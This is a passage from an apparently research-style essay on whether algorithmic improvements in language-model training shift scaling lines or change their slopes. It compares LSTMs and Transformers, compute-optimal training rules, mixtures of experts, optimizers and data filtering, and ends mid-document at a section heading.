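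The 352× in this table is only coincidentally close to the 340× that the gain formula gives at 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain starting from the old method's compute, but their total seems to start from the new model's. The first two factors multiply to about 1,300×, close to the roughly 1,400× that the rounded fits for the LSTM and the older-style Transformer give when starting from the Transformer's compute. Starting from the LSTM's compute gives only about 230×, which would reduce the total from 3,360× to roughly 600×.

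A total of 3,360× is equivalent to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.83× a year in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenization, many small untested innovations or an error in the slopes. At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives total progress of only about 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would give.

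### How reliable is the difference in slope?

The total depends heavily on the 0.026 gap between the exponents of the modern Transformer and the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues made this gap 25% smaller or larger, which would correspond to an LSTM exponent of about 0.074 or 0.060. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed only the slope of its line, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

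The narrower range is more meaningful. A sets the line's height at 1 FLOP, so changing the exponent while holding A fixed shifts the whole line within the measured range. At 10^16 FLOP, this would put the LSTM's reducible loss more than 20% away from the fitted value, which the data rule out. But even the narrower range covers a factor of about 74. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these scenarios, which all assume that the lines stay straight for another five orders of magnitude.

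The statistical error in the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, but it measures how closely the points follow a line, not whether the LSTMs were as good as they could have been. A 25% change in the gap may therefore be reasonable. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, data and the assumed floor. Varying the floor between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the total. Tuning is a bigger concern, because they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, while the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers.

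In one of their own checks, they turned off dropout, which was part of the 2017 settings and randomly disables parts of the network during training. This lowered the best loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, the improvement that about eight times the compute would give at the LSTM's slope. An error of this size would only shift the LSTM's line if it were the same at every model size, but a setting that becomes less suitable as models grow would change the slope. The learning-rate tests also used only 5% of a full training run, and the best rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

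The Transformers got deeper as they got wider, reaching 16 layers at the largest size, while the LSTMs always had one. One layer was reasonable for small models, since two-layer LSTMs did worse at the smallest and largest sizes tested and had a shallower slope. But in earlier experiments on speech, the best LSTMs had one layer for every 256 units of width, and the widest LSTM here had only 384 units. An LSTM with billions of parameters would probably have many layers, so the one-layer line may not describe it.

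The size of the vocabulary also complicates the comparison at this scale. The models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and need a list of numbers for each. At a width of 384, this table holds about 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, but in the largest Transformer it holds less than half of the total. As the models grew, the Transformer therefore gained many parameters outside the table, while the LSTM gained very few. It is hard to know how much of the difference in slope would remain if the table were a small part of each model.

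The short contexts could bias the result in either direction. All the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's training traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. The LSTM could carry information further, but it got no direct training signal for doing so, and a longer span might have improved it. Real language models, though, use contexts of thousands of tokens, where Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that LSTMs fall further behind.

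### Earlier evidence on architecture and slope

Several earlier studies found that a better architecture lowers the error without changing the slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on ever larger portions of each dataset, choosing the best model size for each portion. The exponent differed between domains but was the same for different models within a domain.

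*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) reports a similar result for machine translation. It compares a standard Transformer, a hybrid that read the original sentence with a Transformer and wrote the translation with an LSTM, and a Transformer that used a single network for both jobs. One shared exponent fitted all three closely. This is relevant because the hybrid included an LSTM, but the hybrid could still use attention to read the text, and that may account for most of the Transformer's advantage.

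Both studies also measured slopes against data, not compute. If two designs learn equally fast from extra data, but one needs a much larger network to do so, their slopes will be the same against data but different against compute. So these results are evidence against a general link between architecture and slope, but they don't directly contradict Gundlach and colleagues.

The closest earlier comparison, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), found a difference in slope. Droppo and Elibol trained networks on up to 23,000 hours of recorded speech to predict the next stretch of sound. The networks were identical except for the part that processes earlier sound, which was either an LSTM or a Transformer. The slope against compute was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, with the same irreducible loss for both. Halving the reducible loss therefore took 63.5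 times as much compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times as much with the Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster as the models grew.

The difference is in the same direction as for text, but smaller. A millionfold increase in compute would multiply the Transformer's gain by about 8 at the speech slopes and by about 48 at the text slopes. Speech and text differ enough that we shouldn't expect the same number. Still, the speech result makes it less likely that the text difference comes only from an unlucky choice of settings.

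Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one could change with scale. We would expect this if slopes differ, but curves can also cross because their floors differ or their shape changes.

These findings could be reconciled if architectures fall into a few groups, with nearly the same slope within each group. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current large language models all belong to one such group. They attribute the exponents to three general mechanisms. Loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of how networks turn scores into probabilities, to width because networks pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, and to depth because they average across layers. The details of the architecture and data would then mainly affect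 the coefficients.

This fits the nearly equal exponents of the modern and older-style Transformers. It also gives a possible reason for the LSTM's shallow slope, because a one-layer network can't gain from greater depth. If that is the reason, much of the measured difference comes from how the LSTM was scaled up and not from recurrence itself. Liu and Gore present their view in a position paper and leave open the possibility of groups with better exponents.

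### A recurrent network with nearly the same slope

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives some evidence on whether recurrence is the cause. It compares Transformers with xLSTM, a newer, redesigned LSTM whose compute still grows only linearly with the length of the text. Like a Transformer, xLSTM has many layers and alternates between a part that combines information across tokens and a part that processes each token separately.

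Their experiments were much larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, covering 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These fits left out the irreducible loss, so the two exponents can be compared with each other but not with 0.067 and 0.093. The exponents were also within 0.002 of each other at every higher token-to-parameter ratio tested for both designs.

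So a recurrent network can scale almost as steeply as a Transformer, over a range that includes the 2023 training budget. Reading tokens one by one with a fixed-size memory is therefore probably not enough to produce a shallow slope. The older LSTM's slope may instead depend on its memory design, its single layer or its training.

xLSTM also reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute level tested. The comparison may slightly favour it, because Beck and colleagues trained both designs with a recipe that came from earlier work on xLSTM. But they found a plausible reason for the advantage. When each model had the best size for its compute budget, the two designs had about the same loss at the same number of parameters. xLSTM spends less compute on combining information across tokens, so it can afford more parameters on the same budget.

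This is a complexity gain in the strict sense, from quadratic to linear cost, but it appears almost entirely as a parallel shift because the main comparison kept the context at 8,192 tokens while compute grew. When the context length n is fixed, even a large difference in growth rate only reduces part of the work.

That saving may even shrink as models grow. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, the part of attention that depends on context length n adds a fraction n/(12 × width) to the compute of the rest of a Transformer. For 8,192 tokens, this is about 67% at a width of 1,024 but only 17% at a width of 4,096. This relative decline in attention's quadratic cost might explain why the Transformer's measured slope was slightly steeper than xLSTM's.

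The complexity gain becomes visible as the context grows. When Beck and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, xLSTM's advantage increased with length. For a given compute budget, the best Transformer became much smaller at longer contexts because attention used more of the compute, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. With 16,384 tokens of input, xLSTM also took 30–50% less time to produce its first token than a Transformer of the same size.

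Researchers could also test the extrapolation for the older LSTM directly by training well-tuned LSTMs of several depths at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP, which is far less compute than the largest xLSTM runs used. This would show whether the line with a slope of 0.067 continues.

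## Which other changes alter the slope? Training budgets, experts, optimizers and data

Replacing the LSTM changed the network's architecture. Developers also decide how large a model to train on a given budget, how much of it to use on each token, how to update its parameters and which text to train it on. Most improvements in these choices seem to shift the scaling line without changing its slope much. A few produce gains that grow with compute, and some produce gains that shrink or reverse as compute grows.

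### Dividing compute between parameters and data

By the 6ND rule, a compute budget roughly fixes the product of parameters and training tokens, so a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

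Gundlach and colleagues list the reasons that later studies gave for the earlier error. The models of 2020 were small, and Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters in the vocabulary table, which makes small models look smaller than they are. Suppose the best model grows from 20 million to 200 million parameters when compute grows a hundredfold, which is growth of C^0.5. If the table holds 10 million parameters in the smaller model and 30 million in the larger, the other parameters grow from 10 million to 170 million, or as C^0.62. Kaplan and colleagues also kept the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value, at a constant length. It therefore took up a larger share of short runs and distorted the smallest experiments most.

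To calculate what the error cost, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is exactly right:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They entered the parameters and tokens that the rule of 2020 would choose for compute C, and worked out how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain of the better rule:

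M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in brackets is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little text. Some values from these formulas show how the two rules diverge:

| Compute (FLOP) | Rule of 2020 | Best split | Gain M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 |
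| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.01 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

The gain first shrinks and then grows because the two rules cross. The 2020 rule gives models that are too small below about 10^19 FLOP and too large above it. The gain can't fall below 1 because the calculation assumes the second rule is the best one.

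The gain approaches a simple change of exponent in the limit of large compute, but not over the range in the table. When the loss from parameters falls as N^(−a) and the loss from data as D^(−b), the best split of compute between them gives a slope of ab/(a + b), which is 0.154 here. Under the 2020 rule, the shortage of text eventually dominates and the slope drops to 0.076, so the gain ends up growing as about C^0.51. Gundlach and colleagues suggest using this simpler power law from around 10^23 FLOP, but at that scale it gives a gain of only 3.0, while the full formula gives 7.3.

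The 2020 rule is a scaling law that failed when people extended it. At 10^19 FLOP, a developer who followed it would have measured a slope of 0.149, almost as steep as the best possible 0.154. By 10^24 FLOP, the slope would have fallen to about 0.09. The loss curve alone would not have revealed the cause, because a curve that flattens gradually looks much like one nearing its irreducible loss. To find the error, someone had to train models of many sizes at the same compute and compare them.

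The size of the historical gain is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows which rule many models followed, so the mistake may not have fully affected some developers. The loss formula was also fitted to limited data, and a later refit of the same experiments raised its floor from 1.69 to 1.8.

### Experts that each handle some of the tokens

After attention, each layer of an ordinary Transformer passes every token through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. A layer with 64 experts that sends each token to one of them has 64 times as many feed-forward parameters but does about the same computation per token. Models that use all their parameters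 on every token are called dense.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of making experts smaller and more numerous. Splitting each of 64 experts in half gives 128, and sending each token to two of them instead of one keeps the computation the same. The router can then choose from 8,128 possible pairs instead of 64 single experts, so it can match experts to tokens more closely. The router also gets larger, which slows small models down if the experts become too small.

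After more than a hundred training runs, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a scaling law and used it to find the best design at each compute level. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. The best design also changes with compute, from splitting each standard expert into 8 at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to splitting it into 64 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

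A gain that doubles when compute C increases 100,000-fold grows only as about C^0.06. Over the same range, the fitted lines for the Transformer and the LSTM imply a gain that grows about 25-fold. With expert size held fixed, the fitted exponents combine to give a slope of 0.065 for mixtures of experts and 0.063 for dense models, a difference too small to rely on. So even in the most favourable study, the gain is mainly a large parallel shift with a slight tilt.

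The 40-fold figure is also a very long extrapolation. The largest model had 3.7 billion parameters but used only about 86 million of them on each token, so by the 6ND rule no run reached 10^20 FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 0.47, far below the usual estimates of about 1.7 to 2.0. Even the predicted loss at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.37, is below that range. Irreducible loss depends on the text and how it is tokenized, but if the true value is anywhere near the usual estimates, both curves must flatten well before 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the predicted gap between them has little support.

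*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a law to more than 300 trained models, then tested it at a larger scale by using it to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters. That model achieved the predicted saving of more than sevenfold compared with a dense model. Forethought places this result at 10^22 FLOP. Forethought cites both studies as evidence that the gain grows with compute, and therefore that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale-dependent improvements by using a flat factor of 2.

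The factor of 2 came from earlier comparisons. One found slightly less than a twofold gain, and another found that mixtures of experts approached the performance of dense models that used roughly twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gain from newer ways of scaling the number of experts may grow with compute, but place these methods outside the period they studied. The estimates disagree more about the size of the gain than about its growth, since 7× at 10^22 FLOP is lower than 20× at 10^20. The comparisons use different designs, and counting only FLOP favours large numbers of experts because it ignores memory. The models that Krajewski and colleagues studied hold about 43 times as many parameters as they use on any one token, and all of these parameters take up memory.

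In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and predicted that the gain would disappear, with dense models becoming better beyond a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues reply that this is far too little text for very large models, and that the shortage hurts mixtures of experts more. Their own formula doesn't support the second claim, because above about 1,300 tokens it attributes less loss to limited text for mixtures of experts than for dense models. Still, increasing the text along with the model is the fairer test because, as with the training-budget rule, holding one resource fixed while another grows can make a lasting gain look temporary.

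### Can a better optimizer change the exponent?

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), follows the gradient calculated from a small batch of examples. Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients. At a common setting, this average covers about the last ten steps. Apart from noise, the gradient hardly changes over that span, so momentum does little more than raise the learning rate.

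In *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) asked whether a longer memory would change the scaling exponent. They studied a random-features model, a simple learner that sees its input only through random combinations of the original variables. The input varies in many directions, and the strength of the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−α), where α describes the data and is not the scaling exponent. Training learns the stronger directions faster, which produces a power law.

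Their method, DANA, lengthens the memory in proportion to the number of steps so far. A long memory also accumulates noise, which can make training diverge, so DANA reduces the weight on the memory as the model or the run grows. Ferbach and colleagues proved that DANA has better exponents than SGD when α is above 1/2, while ordinary momentum has the same exponents as SGD. Below 1/2, DANA does no worse than SGD, and Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any such method can do better.

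For α = 1, the formulas imply that t steps of the best version do nearly as much as t^1.5 steps of SGD, ignoring constant factors and assuming the model is large enough. Ten thousand steps would then do about as much as a million steps of SGD. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss falls from S to about S^(2/3), which is a complexity gain in the strict sense. At a fixed model size, the compute-equivalent gain grows as about C^(1/3), the same as when the number of operations in an algorithm falls from n³ to n².

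Ferbach and colleagues also trained LSTMs on text, where DANA had a steeper slope than SGD. But developers of language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. Both adjust the step size for each parameter, so the practical question is whether a longer memory improves on them.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* tested this on Transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the new method to reach the same loss, so the new method saved up to about 29%. The gain grew with model size. Even if the two methods had been equal at the smallest size, reaching 1.4× over a roughly 3,300-fold range of compute would mean that the gain grew only as C^0.04. This is much slower than C^(1/3) and about the same as the difference between the modern and older-style Transformers.

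How quickly the weight on the memory decreased also affected whether the method's gain appeared to grow or shrink with scale. One setting gave a gain that grew, while another did better than AdamW at first but lost part of its advantage in larger models. These runs used small batches, and tests with larger batches were preliminary.

Another approach is preconditioning, which rescales the gradient so that weak directions learn about as fast as strong ones. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured its effect in random-feature regression. With data meant to resemble natural language, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.12 for ordinary gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW, and 0.31 for both the strongest preconditioner and a stand-in for Muon, a newer optimizer that equalises directions within each weight matrix. The differences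 were much smaller when the directions had more similar strengths.

These figures probably overstate what preconditioning can do for a given amount of compute. Gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps, whereas the strongest preconditioner solved the problem directly, so part of the difference in slope may come from gradient descent having too few steps on the larger models. Solving the problem directly also takes a lot of compute as models grow, and Ramani and Jain caution that they compared models by parameters, not FLOP. The 95% interval for gradient descent's slope is also wide, at roughly 0.05 to 0.18.

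Results from actual language models conflict. Ramani and Jain report that in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the advantage of Muon and a similar optimizer over AdamW shrank from about 1.4× in small models to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's gain also shrank with scale in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*. But Ramani and Jain also cite Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who kept the advantage constant at about 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters by carefully adjusting the optimizers' settings as models grew. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from settings that suit only small models, though none of these results shows an advantage that grows with scale.

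The older change from SGD to Adam also seems to have been a parallel shift. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between the two optimizers, and the change accounts for the 1.67× optimizer gain in their ablations. But their SGD runs were unstable, and they could hardly scale them beyond a batch size of 128, so this comparison is weaker than the one between older and newer Transformers.

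Lee and colleagues, whose seven optimizers all had the same data exponent after tuning, show how a false difference in slope can arise. In their model, one part of the loss shrinks as the weights grow larger, and another shrinks as the weights turn toward the right direction. Under SGD, both parts fall with an exponent of about 1/3. Under Adam, the first falls faster, with an exponent of 0.48, and the second much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.08. Adam's curve is therefore steep at first and shallow later if the learning rate is the same throughout. Choosing the best learning rate for each amount of data removes the difference between the two optimizers, so a comparison of slopes needs a new learning-rate search at every scale. The result doesn't contradict Ferbach and colleagues' proof, because none of the seven optimizers used DANA's lengthening memory.

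### Discarding training data

A well-trained model learns very little from most training examples, so choosing the right ones could in principle change how fast it learns. For example, a model might have to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. After 20 random examples, the point could still lie anywhere in a range about 0.1 wide. If each example is instead chosen at the middle of the remaining range, 20 examples narrow it to about a millionth. The error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they are random, and exponentially when they are chosen this way.

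The exponential fall in loss that Gundlach and colleagues mention comes from *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022). Pruning can keep only examples that someone has already collected, so the exponential saving is in training compute, not in data collection. In the illustration, a random pool would need about a million examples to contain the 20 best ones, and someone would have to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues add that in practice most datasets differ only moderately in how well models trained on them perform.

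Developers usually filter web text by simpler rules, such as removing repetitive pages or keeping only those that a classifier rates highly. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this still helps with ample compute. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest 2.1%. They then trained increasingly large models, for increasingly long, on the full sample and on each filtered version, and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text.

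At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of the five filtered versions, even after training on 100 billion tokens. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner.

One reason is repetition. Training on 10 billion tokens takes about 15 passes through the full sample but more than 700 through the strictest selection, and by then the model has little left to learn from it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same reversal for models trained on images and captions. A filter that kept about 10% of the data helped at first, but the unfiltered data did better once training had repeated each selected example around 32 times. According to the paper, a larger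 pool would postpone the reversal.

The other reason is that large models learn from poor text without much harm. Mohri and colleagues added web pages to the sample after putting each page's words in random order. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters learned more from the sample mixed with up to four times as much scrambled text than from the sample alone, presumably because related words still appeared near each other. The scrambled pages did make it worse at predicting the first word of a normal page, when it can't yet tell which kind of page it is reading. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network has room to process good and bad text separately, and prove a version of this for a simple linear model. They don't expect false text that looks reliable to be similarly harmless.

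<br>

The largest models are still far from this reversal. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better than text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common set of filters, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. It took about three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would become better at around 10^30 FLOP. They estimated that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

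The two extrapolation methods gave similar totals but imply very different models. The first assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10^30 FLOP means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the archive. The second assumes four passes, which means about 170 trillion parameters. Both extend a trend from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive, which is risky given what happened to the 2020 rule. The direction of the change seems much better established than its date. Both the direction and the date apply only when good text is scarce, because a developer who could keep collecting new high-quality text would have no reason to stop filtering.

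Developers can also change a slope on purpose by filtering the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes text on a chosen subject so that a model will be bad at it. On that subject, the loss of models trained on the filtered data falls with a smaller exponent, so they lag further behind ordinary models as compute grows. This is strong evidence that data can affect the slope, but only for a particular kind of text. If the subject makes up a small share of ordinary writing, the average loss would barely change.

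### What makes a gain grow with scale?

Theory and experiments both suggest that a setting that stays fixed while everything else grows tends to give a constant gain at best. A ten-step memory covers 1% of a 1,000-step run but only 0.001% of a million-step run, whereas DANA's memory always covers the same share. The best size for experts, relative to the layer they replace, also shrinks as compute grows. A filter that always keeps 13% of a fixed archive causes data to be repeated more and more as compute grows, so a developer would do better to loosen it. In each case, the best results come from changing the setting at the right rate. The 2020 rule changed the model's size with compute, but at the wrong rate, which made the slope shallower.

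Changing a setting with scale alters the slope only if the change acts on whatever accounts for most of the remaining loss. Lee and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each amount of data and still found the same exponent for every optimizer. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a shortage of text would account for 91% of the reducible loss of a model that followed the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text at 10^24 FLOP. An architecture that used its parameters perfectly could remove only the other 9%, while a better split between parameters and text would cut the compute needed by a factor of 18. DANA is effective in the random-features model for the same reason, since most of the remaining loss there comes from weak directions that SGD learns too slowly.

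The source of a real language model's remaining loss is much harder to identify. If the loss comes mainly from weak patterns the model has not yet learned, optimizers with a longer memory or a better preconditioner should steepen the slope. If it comes mainly from correct predictions that are not yet confident enough, as in Lee and colleagues' model, these optimizers should only shift the line. The small gains on Transformers so far fit the second explanation better, but they would also fit the first if the optimizers' settings were still far from optimal for large models.

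## Why the gains are hard to observe directly

To find out whether a gain depends on scale, we need to compare the old and new methods at both small and large scale. For language models, nobody has trained the old methods with modern amounts of compute, so researchers have instead inferred the gains from published models, which differ in many ways at once.

### A comparison with all four cases

The full comparison is feasible for SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows the average number solved.

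| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. But the lead is small, and it disappears if we count the formulas that at least one of the three solvers could solve, because both combinations then reach 124.

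The new computer helped the new solvers more than the old ones, letting them solve 97 more formulas, compared with 27 more for the old solvers. Some of this difference may be due to tuning rather than better algorithms. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer, with 195 formulas, but solved only 77 on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design relies on modern hardware.

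Donald Knuth wrote his solvers in a uniform style, so they give a cleaner comparison. His version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s, which guesses values and backtracks when a guess fails, solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. His version of its successor, which also learns a new rule from each failure, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The older method did benefit from the new computer when a second program simplified the formulas first, going from 4 to 45.

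The table also shows how hard it is to guess a missing case from the other three. The old solvers solved 80 formulas on the new computer. Without that result, we would estimate 150 if we assumed that the new solvers add the same number of formulas on both computers, and 108 if we assumed that they multiply the number by the same factor.

Even this experiment couldn't cover every scale. Fichte and colleagues left out recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer, although a difference in growth rate would be clearest on large problems. The source code of one old solver also seems to be lost, and another no longer runs on modern systems.

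### Telling exponential from polynomial growth

To measure how quickly running time grows with problem size, we need problems of many known sizes, not just one set of formulas tested on two computers. The travelling salesman problem is convenient because its size is the number of stops.

*Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) describes a family of maps built to be difficult for Concorde, a leading exact solver. On maps with 52 to 200 stops, Concorde's average running time was close to 0.480 × 1.0724^n seconds, where n is the number of stops. By this formula, the time doubles with about every ten additional stops, rising from 18 seconds for 52 stops to six and a half days for 200.

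A power law can pass through the same two points if the time grows as about n^7.7. The two curves differ in between and beyond:

| Stops | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 100 | 9 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 200 | 6.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 400 | 21,000 years | 3.7 years |

Measurements near 100 stops can therefore show which curve fits better, even though an exponential-time run at 400 stops would take too long to finish. Researchers can also fit both curves to run times on small maps and check which one better predicts the times on larger maps.

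A measured growth rate depends on both the algorithm and the kind of problem it is tested on, so the result applies only to the kind of map tested. *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions* (Hoos and Stützle, 2014) found that some of the most widely studied kinds, including maps with stops scattered at random over a plane, are much easier than earlier theory and experiments had suggested.

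In *On the Empirical Scaling of Running Time for Finding Optimal Solutions* (2017), Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to both exact and inexact solvers. They could still require every solver to find an optimal route. Language models have no such fixed target, so researchers instead measure how loss changes with compute, which requires training runs over a wide range of scales.

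### Why nobody trains a very large LSTM

An LSTM run at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM run in the comparison with Transformers. Training an LSTM to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP would take far more, about 3 × 10^25 FLOP according to the fitted lines.

A single large run wouldn't be enough either, because a poor result could mean that the LSTM scales badly or that its settings were wrong. Gundlach and colleagues consider it infeasible to search thoroughly for the right settings at every scale for much larger models. At each model size, their eight short learning-rate tests added up to 40% of a full run. Testing each rate with eight values of a second setting would take more than three full runs.

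Better settings can also overturn an accepted result. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a small gap with the right settings. A developer has little reason to pay for all this, since it would probably produce a worse model than the one it already has.

### Estimating progress from published models

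Ho and colleagues collected published results, so they didn't need new large training runs. They found about 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They could use 231 of these, published between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the loss, date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

They then fitted a scaling law in which algorithms make every parameter and every token more useful over time. In simplified form, it is

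L = A·(N·e^(g·t))^(−α) + B·(D·e^(h·t))^(−β)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The rates g and h describe how quickly algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. If both improve by 50% a year, a model needs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times less compute each year for the same loss. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss, which the data couldn't determine well, but adding it changed the estimated rate of progress little.

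The best estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval compounds into a wide range, from about a 190-fold reduction in required compute at the slow end to about a 17-million-fold reduction at the fast end. The well-known figure of 22,000-fold lies between them. Ho and colleagues caution that they don't directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

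Ho and colleagues separately estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain as 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7 for the latter. (The figure of 60 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them seems to be one that Ho and colleagues quote from an earlier study of translation.) The fitted LSTM and Transformer lines imply a gain in the hundreds or thousands at 10^22 FLOP. One reason for the disagreement is that in Ho and colleagues' formula, the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain can barely grow with compute.

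### Were changes in slope really negligible?

Ho and colleagues did test whether the exponents had changed. They compared versions of their formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others:

| What the formula allows | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Steady progress, fixed exponents | 0.0486 |
| Steady progress and changing exponents | 0.0486 |
| Steady progress, separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
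| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No progress | 0.0631 |

When the formula allowed progress only through changing exponents, it predicted no better than a formula with no progress. When it also allowed steady progress, steady progress accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Ho and colleagues therefore call progress through changing exponents negligible.

I would be cautious about this conclusion, because the test may have been unable to find such a change.

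It let the exponents change in proportion to the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The fitted coefficients were at most around 0.01, so an exponent would change by at most about 0.00005 over that period. A change of 0.026, the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, would need a coefficient of about 5.

Giving Transformers their own exponents is a more direct test for a change of slope. It didn't improve the predictions, but the data are poorly suited to the test. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, Ho and colleagues found it hard to distinguish even the Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws, which have very different exponents. The early recurrent networks were also mostly small and the later Transformers mostly large, so there are few models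 where the scaling lines of the two architectures would be furthest apart. The test gives little evidence for a change of slope, but it can't rule one out.

### How one invention can look like many

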